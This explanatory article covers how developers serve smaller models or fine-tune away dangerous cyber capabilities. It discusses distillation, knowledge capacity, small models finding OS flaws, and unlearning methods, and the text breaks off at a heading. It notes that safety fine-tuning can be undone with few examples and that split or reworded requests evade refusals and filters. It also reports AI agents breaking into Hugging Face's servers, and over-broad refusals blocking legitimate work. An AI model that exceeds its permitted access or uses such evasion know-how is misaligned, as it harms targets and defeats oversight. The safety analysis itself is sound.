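# Serving a smaller AI model or removing its dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning

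## What does it mean to adjust a model, and why do it?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm if someone misused it, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to design pathogens. A developer that finds one can keep the model to itself or release it behind safeguards. It can also adjust what it serves, either by replacing the model with a smaller or weaker one, or by training the model further so that it loses the dangerous ability but keeps its other abilities.

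Anthropic faced this decision in early 2026, when its tests showed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It reported this in the model's system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its plans for the model, reports that one flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because finding such flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations for defensive work. Nine days later, it released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the general public. Anthropic had tried to "differentially reduce"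 this model's cyber skills during training, according to Bathgate's *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities*.

Both adjustments had appeared together three years earlier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper includes a table of "deployment safety controls", which a developer can change when an evaluation gives worrying results. Most rows leave the model as it is and change how many people use it, for what purposes, with which tools, with how much autonomy and under how much monitoring. In the last row, "Adjustments to model", the developer could "decide to deploy" a smaller version or "attempt to remove certain dangerous capabilities via fine-tuning", that is, by further training on a small, chosen set of data. The choice of verbs matters because a developer that has a smaller model can serve it immediately,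 but fine-tuning may not remove the capabilities.

Removal also suits some dangers better than others. The dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list include cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, but also persuasion and long-horizon planning, and a developer could hardly remove planning without ruining the model for ordinary work. To keep the smaller model available as an option, they advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. They also warned that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment of a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model might pose an extreme risk.

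### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Mechanically, a language model is a very long calculation. A computer turns the text of a request into numbers, combines them with billions of others that stay fixed, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The fixed numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a model's size is how many it has. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

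Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The computer predicts the next fragment of an existing text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and shifts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The model learns to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) in the same way it learns to write sonnets, so there is no single file or line of code that an engineer could delete to remove that ability.

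Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, with far less data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They also use it for refusal training, in which the examples pair dangerous requests with refusals. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to make the model worse at one thing without changing its other abilities.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send in requests, while the weights of an open-weight model are available for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Companies with closed models control your dealings with the helper, whereas an open-weight model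 is one that "you just get to take home". Open-weight models are also capable enough for this difference to matter. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

### A longer list of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, expanded the table of Shevlane and colleagues into a toolbox for models already in use.

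| Group | Corrections |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups; admit only those on an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the model's calls to other software, users' prompts, the number of users, or the number of applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorten the text the model can take in at once; reset sessions; stop users from fine-tuning; filter outputs; remove dangerous capabilities; limit how many users one copy of the model deals with; limit autonomy |
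| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications; "narrow" the model to one application; limit its tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; cut the power; destroy the model; bar redeployment until an independent review |

The smaller model appears in one of the worked scenarios, as the less capable system that safety-critical customers fall back on when a company withdraws its main model. It is not listed separately here.

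O'Brien, Ee and Williams list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods for removing dangerous capabilities. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In a footnote, they note that such training steers the model away from dangerous outputs rather than directly removing a capability. They think it may still belong in the category, to the extent that it effectively removes the capability for the model's users. That argument is fair for the models they have in mind, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. They expressly exclude open-source models, for which they call their restrictions "largely unenforceable". The argument fails for those models because users can train them too.

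### Ability, refusal, filtering and access

Suppose someone pastes in part of a web browser's source code and asks for a working program that uses a flaw in the code to take over a visitor's computer.

A model without the ability may well answer confidently and at length, but the program will not run as intended, and rewording the request does not help. Government testers saw something close to this in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent cyber-capable models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that on 41 tasks involving V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 never managed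 to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 on average. It failed even though its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting such work.

But a claim that a model "cannot" do something must specify the task. As that headline indicates, the same model got through a simulated attack on a network. The claim also depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into bringing out a model's best performance. Shevlane and colleagues illustrate how abilities go unnoticed with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its results considerably.

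A model with refusal training responds to the browser request by saying it can't help, but the ability is still in its weights. Someone who rephrases the request, or breaks it into innocent-looking steps, may still get the program. In some of its risk evaluations, Anthropic uses a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview that has no safeguards, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model can do.

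Filtering happens outside the model. A separate model, called a safeguard classifier, checks the request, the answer or both. It can block an exploit that the main model would have written or has already written, and the user then sees a notice or an answer from a weaker fallback model. A developer can switch a filter off without changing the weights. The American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, though the public versions have them on. The 20 tasks out of 41 therefore measure what those models can do, and are little evidence of what an ordinary customer could have got from them.

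Access control stops most people from sending the browser request to the model, but lets an engineer at an approved organisation send it and receive a working exploit to study and patch. Developers often combine this with filtering. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for versions of its models with fewer blocking classifiers.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, divides the field in nearly the same way. It has a category for each of the four: capability limitation for ability, behavioural alignment for refusal, detection and intervention for filtering, and access control. A fifth category, supporting ecosystem measures, covers help for outsiders, such as sharing information about threats with governments. The labels matter because the person who was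 denied the exploit often cannot tell which safeguard stopped it, and the safeguards fail in very different circumstances.

### Where the safeguard sits

Publishing the weights is one such circumstance. Classifiers and lists of approved customers are part of the developer's service, so they do not come with the download. Refusals do, because they are in the weights, but someone who wants to remove them can soon do so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can undo a model's safety fine-tuning, delete code meant to prevent harmful uses, or fine-tune the model for harmful work directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse. The developer also cannot correct a mistake afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues,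 2025) points out that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it. The main thing the developer still controls is what the model can do, and it has to settle that before release.

Developers seem to have drawn this conclusion. Moonshot, which planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed cyber-related material from the model's training data. Tencent cut back cyber functions in its Hy4 model before release, while American companies have been restricting access to their most cyber-capable systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

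If a developer removes an ability by fine-tuning, though, the change is also in the weights, where a user's own fine-tuning can alter it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more training can revive them. So the developers who most need removal can rely least on this inexpensive method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists unlearning that better resists tampering as something researchers still need to develop.

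The case for removing a capability is weaker when the model is closed, because the developer can use a filter instead. Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to patch it or exploit it, so removing that skill from a model also takes it away from defenders. A filter leaves the skill in place, and the developer can lift the filter for one customer and tighten it for another. Anthropic has described roughly this approach for Mythos-class models, saying it plans to build safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before serving the models widely. The Frontier Model Forum gave a more practical reason in June 2025, writing that developers relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment because they could implement and assess those more reliably than unlearning or distillation (training one model to imitate another).

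Filters take computing power, slow the answers down, and can miss a dangerous request that a user splits into harmless-looking parts or spreads over several accounts. They also block people doing legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. The company turned to open-weight models for help, as CBS News reported.

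A filter also protects only as long as the weights stay secret, because whoever takes the weights of a closed model gets it without its classifiers. In one scenario that O'Brien, Ee and Williams consider, the weights of a company's most powerful model leak, and it in effect becomes open-source overnight. A developer that doubts its own security therefore shares some of Moonshot's reasons for caring about what its model's weights contain.

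### Capability limitation and its caveat

Removing dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning is a form of what the Forum calls capability limitation, which means changing a model's weights or training process so that the model lacks the harmful knowledge or ability. The Forum's examples are data filtering (leaving dangerous material out of the training data), unlearning and distillation. It discusses distillation as a way to make specialised models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Serving an existing smaller model is not among the examples, although it limits capability less selectively than any of them.

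The Forum cautions that researchers are still studying how well all these measures work, and that people can get round them by putting the missing knowledge back, either by fine-tuning the model or by placing the knowledge in its context window, the text it can use while it answers. In the browser example, a user could paste in a manual on how such flaws work along with the source code. This presumably helps most when the model lacks facts, and much less when it lacks the skill to put a long attack together, because a page of text does not supply that skill.

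A model may be able to infer the removed knowledge from related material it still has, such as general chemistry, without anyone restoring it. Removing that related material too would make the model much less useful in science, medicine and security. The Forum classes unlearning and distillation as "exploratory methods" and warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may be enough to restore an unlearned capability.

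## What does a smaller model lose, and what does it keep?

A user with a hundred training examples cannot revive a dangerous ability that a smaller model never learnt. But a developer can't assume the model never learnt it, because as models shrink they lose some abilities quickly and keep others almost intact.

### Three ways to make a smaller model

The simplest way to get a smaller model is to train a second one from scratch with fewer parameters. Those parameters start as random numbers, as the large model's did, and the developer can choose different training data.

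Pruning sets many of the trained large model's weights to zero. Typical methods run a small sample of text through the model and, in each layer, pick the weights whose removal changes that layer's output least. Some methods then adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Pruning takes little compute because it doesn't need a new training run.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the student sees only which fragment of text actually came next. In distillation it sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next fragment. If the teacher gives fragment w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), the usual loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

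L = Σ p(w) · log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

where the sum runs over all fragments, and training averages the result over all positions in the text. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a", and the teacher gives "cough" 0.7, "rash" 0.2 and "headache" 0.1, while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.085, and training raises the student's figure for "cough" and lowers the other two. The student also learns that a rash is twice as likely here as a headache, which it could not have learnt from one sentence ending in "cough". Developers often divide the scores behind both sets of probabilities by a number above 1, called the temperature, so that unlikely fragments count for more.

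People outside the company usually see only a closed model's text, not its probabilities. They can still train a student on that text, with a loss of −log q(w) for each fragment w the teacher wrote. Whether it trains on text or probabilities, the student copies the teacher's behaviour on the chosen prompts, not the teacher's weights. It gets no direct evidence of abilities that those prompts didn't bring out.

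### Facts take up room

A model cannot work out the year a particular museum opened. It has to store the year in its weights, and each additional museum takes more room. But once a model has learnt a method of long division, it can apply that method to any numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and trained models only on these people's biographies. Because they had made up the facts, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared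 about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact had appeared only 100 times.

One invented person's details contain about 47 bits of information. The birth date accounts for 16 bits, and the city, university, subject and employer account for between 6 and 9 each. The place of work adds none because the employer determines it. The table applies these estimates to two common model sizes.

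| | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for facts seen 1,000 times | 2 billion bits (250 megabytes) | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) |
| Equivalent number of biographies | about 43 million | about 340 million |
| Capacity for facts seen 100 times | 1 billion bits | 8 billion bits |
| Capacity with weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.7 billion bits | 5.6 billion bits |

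The last row concerns quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely, without changing the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Real models probably store less than the table suggests, because their training text is much messier. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful documents, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut that loss to a factor of 2.

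For safety, it matters that these limits restrict only how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store more than all of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. The smaller model in the table could store 250 megabytes, enough for many laboratory manuals. A small model must leave out most of what a large one stores, but its training data determine what it leaves out, so it may well keep a dangerous fact that appeared often in training.

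### Using the prompt takes less

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested whether reasoning over supplied text is as sensitive to size. They pruned open models of up to 33 billion parameters and asked them trivia questions, first with no help and then with a passage that contained the answer. In another version, the passage gave a made-up answer, so a model that relied on its memory would get the question wrong. They also showed the models 32 rows of numbers that a hidden rule had sorted into classes and asked them to classify a new row. Stored facts don't help with this task. The table gives the share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

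| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 30–40% |
| Answer from a supplied passage | 50–60% |
| Follow a passage that contradicts memory | 70% |
| Work out a hidden rule from examples | 60–70% |

To check whether this result was specific to pruning, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with OPT, a family of models that Meta had trained separately at several sizes on the same amount of text. Moving from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory. When the model was given a passage containing the answer, even a 6.7-billion-parameter version stayed within 5% of the 30-billion one. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters a model needs grows with the number of independent facts, while a small set of weights can handle learning from examples in general.

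The tasks are short, and a model that can sort rows of four numbers may be very bad at planning a break-in. But the result supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that users can put missing knowledge back through the prompt, and it weakens the case for a smaller model when the danger comes from facts a user can look up. Jin and colleagues recommend giving small models retrieved documents to make up for lost knowledge.

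*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li of Pine AI, 2026; not the Li of the biographies) tested the first half of this picture on a much larger scale, with 1,400 factual questions and 201 present-day models. The questions range from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model should score about 14 points above a 1-billion-parameter one.

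Models a tenth the size scored nearly 30 points lower on questions of middling difficulty, but only 7 points lower on the easiest of the seven levels. On the hardest level the gap was about 2 points, because even the largest models rarely answered correctly. A developer that swaps in a smaller model should therefore expect it to keep common knowledge and lose specialist detail, which is roughly the desired result if the specialist detail is what makes the model dangerous.

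In a mixture-of-experts model, each fragment of text passes through only some of the weights, so the model has a total size and a smaller "active" size. Li also found that total size predicted factual scores better than active size, so a model that needs little compute because few of its weights are active may still contain a lot of factual knowledge.

Some caution is in order because this is a preprint by one author, and its design favours a link between size and knowledge. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and threw out those that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right. This may partly explain the size of the slope.

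### GPT-2 and ESM3

The best-known attempt to use model size as a safeguard came before any of these measurements. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full model because it was concerned about malicious uses, such as generating fake news stories, and released a much smaller one. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called this a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions.

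| Date in 2019 | Parameters released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions and gave four research organisations access to the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. By November, OpenAI reported that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

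Holding back the full model gave researchers nine months to study it, and probably could not have given them many more. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A model's size can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. The full model had twice as many parameters as the August release, but readers gave its text barely higher credibility scores.

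From May 2019 onwards, OpenAI treated the smaller versions as steps towards publishing the full model. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models for biology, separated the small and full versions more lastingly in 2024 with ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It published the weights of a version with 1.4 billion parameters but withheld those of the largest, which has 98 billion. The company evidently did not want to rely on small size alone, because it also left proteins from viruses and listed toxins out of the small model's training data. If the open version turns out to be poor at viral proteins, nobody can therefore attribute that to its size alone.

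### More ability per parameter

A parameter count is also a poor guide to ability over time, because developers keep getting more out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of this that they call capability density. They first work out how model size relates to test scores for a series of reference models. For any other model, they find the size N̂ at which a reference model would reach the same score, and divide it by the model's actual size N:

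density = N̂ / N

A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the team later extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published that version in November 2025.

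At that pace, density grows about elevenfold a year, so an 8-billion-parameter model would match a model of about 86 billion parameters from the year before. A developer that decided 8 billion parameters was a safe size would have to reconsider a year later. However, the trend describes the best open models on five public tests, and an average small model does worse. Xiao and colleagues also found that pruned and distilled models usually have lower density than the models they came from. A developer that prunes its flagship will therefore probably get a model that is weak for its size, while a newly trained small model could be surprisingly strong.

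Stored facts seem to be an exception. If the densing law held for them, Li's factual scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero. So the assumption that smaller models are safer is strongest for dangers that depend on many obscure facts, and much weaker for dangers that depend on skill. Writing exploits looks more like a skill, though it also draws on facts.

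Extra computation at answer time widens that difference. Many models can now write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with hard reasoning and lets a developer or user make up for a smaller model by running it for longer. This helps much less with missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without this "thinking mode" and found that scores rose in 18 cases, with an average gain of 2.3 points across all 30. Scores improved most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the most obscure ones. Presumably the extra steps help a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which Li takes to spend longer on each answer, mostly scored about one point higher than the standard versions.

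### Price is not size

Companies have good commercial reasons to make cheaper models nearly as capable as expensive ones. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to its flagship, Astra, at about a fifth of the cost. If that is right, serving Sol instead of Astra would take little away from customers, and perhaps little from attackers.

It doesn't follow that Sol has a fifth of Astra's parameters. A price reflects the hardware, the number of weights that are active at once, how many requests the company can process together, and what it thinks customers will pay. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and no model that Li used to relate scores to size was larger. At advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack with this model cost about $1.19, against roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier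 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Developers of closed models rarely disclose parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. Li says estimates from price and speed can be off by a factor of two or more, and estimates from factual knowledge by a factor of about three in either direction. Refusals make the factual-knowledge estimates less accurate still, because each refusal counts as a missing fact. This method gives 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has used as a fallback model, and 892 billion for the older Opus 4.5. Li does not think the models shrank, because the later ones refuse far more questions. When a developer announces that it will serve a "smaller" model, outsiders can therefore usually verify only that it is cheaper or scores lower.

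### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), Stanislav Fort reported giving eight cheap or open-weight models some of the flaws that Anthropic credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding. This directly tests whether a model has to be large to be dangerous. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding vulnerabilities with whichever model suits the task, so he has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the system around it.

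All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. The smallest had 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion were active. But Fort had already isolated the function that contained the flaw. He told the models that it handled data from the network and asked them to look for security problems, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the function among millions of lines of code.

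The models also reported flaws far too readily. Fort gave six of them the repaired version of the function, three times each. Three models reported a flaw every time, and only one, GPT-OSS-120b, correctly judged the code safe in all three runs. The models differed sharply on a subtler flaw, the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

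In *System Over Model*, Fort then gave the models less help. He built a simple scanner that gives a model one whole file at a time and has it write a short security briefing, look for flaws, and review its own findings several times. The file with the FreeBSD flaw was 1,653 lines long. The 20-billion-parameter model found the flaw in two runs out of three and GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three. Neither model reported it in the repaired file in any run. The extra rounds of review are a kind of answer-time computation, and they filter out many of a weak model's mistakes.

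Fort also ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in OpenAI's range. The scanner produced hundreds of reports. People reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising ones with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The scans and experiments cost less than $100 in total. But Fort had written the prompts for one family of flaws common in this sort of code. The scanner also reliably caught only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, an encryption library.

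The two tests are strong evidence that a small model can help find serious flaws, but they largely don't test whether it can exploit them, which is the more dangerous step. Fort asked the models to discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible outlines, but he did not have them build and run a working attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for this flaw without human help, as well as a browser exploit that linked four vulnerabilities. A smaller replacement could therefore be fairly safe when it comes to building attacks and still be useful to defenders, who need to find and fix flaws more often than exploit them.

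### A few months behind

The protection that a weaker model offers fades as open-weight models improve. In the summer of 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. It used 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

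AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did little to bring out their best performance. It warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

The models in this comparison are not small, so the lag is evidence about weaker models but little evidence about smaller ones. It matters to a developer that holds back its best model and serves an older one. The older model is safer only relative to the new one, and within months anyone may be able to download a similar model without safeguards. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Serving a weaker model gives them time in much the same way, and the benefit depends on what they fix in the meantime.

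### What Kimi K3 lacked

A model's size does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing in the 41 browser tasks of the British and American evaluation.

Those tasks belong to ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that starts from a known flaw and gives credit for each stage towards a full exploit, such as crashing the program or gaining control over its memory. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 therefore made real progress on many tasks but never completed a full exploit.

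It did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models managed six and seven. An attacker can try again, and if the true rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the first failures might well give the attacker away.

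The Decoder, a news site, suggested that the pattern could be explained by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to make Kimi K3. Anthropic's safeguard classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming and very few exploits. A model trained on them could match Fable on general tests and still lack its offensive cyber skills. The American models were tested without those safeguards, so their scores reflect abilities that would rarely appear in answers from the public service.

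This explanation is plausible given how distillation works, but the evidence is thin. It depends on an accusation, and the two institutes did not endorse the explanation. A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was a few months behind in cyber skills, like other open-weight models, and that full exploits are the last thing a model learns to produce. In its own tests, the security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 could solve several self-contained problems, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular attributed the remaining gap less to a lack of basic knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation on course. These findings fit poorly with the idea that filtering removed a whole subject from the student model's training, though it could still have removed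 the hardest examples.

Someone could separate the two explanations by training two students of the same size from the same teacher, one on filtered answers and one on unfiltered answers, and comparing how well they write exploits. If the filtered student were worse only at exploits, a developer could use distillation to leave out a skill deliberately, and choosing which of the teacher's answers to train on would matter more than making the student smaller. Researchers have already tried a version of this by distilling a model after unlearning.

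## How does fine-tuning suppress a single capability?

Distilling a model after unlearning helps only if the unlearning changed the teacher. Researchers try to do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how deeply they change the model. Refusal training changes the reply to a dangerous request. Gradient ascent and related methods make particular dangerous texts less probable, and deeper methods disrupt the internal activity the model would use to produce its answer.

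Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data on which the model should get worse, and a retain set, the data on which its performance should stay the same. Ideally, the finished model behaves like one that never saw the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that data would produce such a model but costs too much, so developers use fine-tuning to approximate it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found that none of the methods they reviewed reached this ideal. They accept a weaker result for copyrighted text, where it may be enough that the model stops reproducing the text, but not for dangerous knowledge. "Suppression" is therefore a safer word than "erasure" for most of what follows, because the model no longer shows the ability in ordinary use but its weights may still contain it.

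### Refusal training

In its simplest form, refusal training fine-tunes a model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses two answers to each request: a preferred one, such as a refusal, and a rejected one, such as a working exploit. Let r₊ be the model's current probability of giving the preferred answer, divided by its probability before fine-tuning, and let r₋ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is

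L = −(1/β) · log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a setting that controls how soon the loss levels off. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it used to be, or the exploit less likely.

The loss depends only on the probabilities of these answers, so it can fall to a low value without the model losing any of its knowledge about browsers. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites evidence that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the weights very little, and hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) notes that after such training a simple classifier can still detect harmful content in the model's activations.

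An advantage of refusal training over the deeper methods is that it can take context into account. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes it as training a model to use its abilities selectively, according to how legitimate and harmless a request seems. Such a model could help a programmer find a flaw in her own code but refuse to attack a stranger's server. However, the model can usually judge only from the conversation, and a user can make up the context.

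Training a model to refuse some requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model ignorant of certain people by training it to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. Models trained this way, or with DPO, tended to give the same answer to common-sense questions.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training shifts the weights in whichever direction makes a text more probable. Gradient ascent shifts them in the opposite direction, using the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the loss is

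L = average over the forget set of log π(y|x)

and training pushes it down, so that the dangerous answers become less and less probable. To protect the model's other abilities, developers usually add a retain term, which is just ordinary training on the retain set:

L = (average over the forget set of log π) − λ · (average over the retain set of log π)

A larger λ gives more weight to keeping the model intact.

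Shankar and colleagues argue that gradient ascent takes a model down a new training path, which leaves its underlying representations largely unchanged. They reject the intuition that gradient ascent runs training backwards until the knowledge is gone.

Gradient ascent can also wreck the model. In ordinary training, each update raises the score of a fragment of text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the fragment's current probability, so learning slows as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of this update, which makes it weak while the model is still confident of the dangerous answer and strongest once the answer has become improbable, when there is nothing left to gain. The loss also has no lower bound, because log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero.

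Zhang and colleagues call the result "catastrophic collapse". They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They taught all 200 authors to Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, then tried to make it forget some of them. With two authors to forget, gradient ascent came closest to the ideal at the sixth update and then got rapidly worse, with or without a retain term. Stopping at the peak would avoid the worst of this, but the timing of the peak varied between runs with no pattern they could see. In a run with ten authors to forget, gradient ascent without a retain term soon reduced the model's general performance to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish.

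Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, attribute the gibberish to a loss that lowers the probability of the dangerous answer without specifying what should replace it. Probabilities add up to one, so other outputs become more likely. These may be random fragments, an invented fact, or perhaps the same dangerous answer in different words.

### Negative preference optimisation

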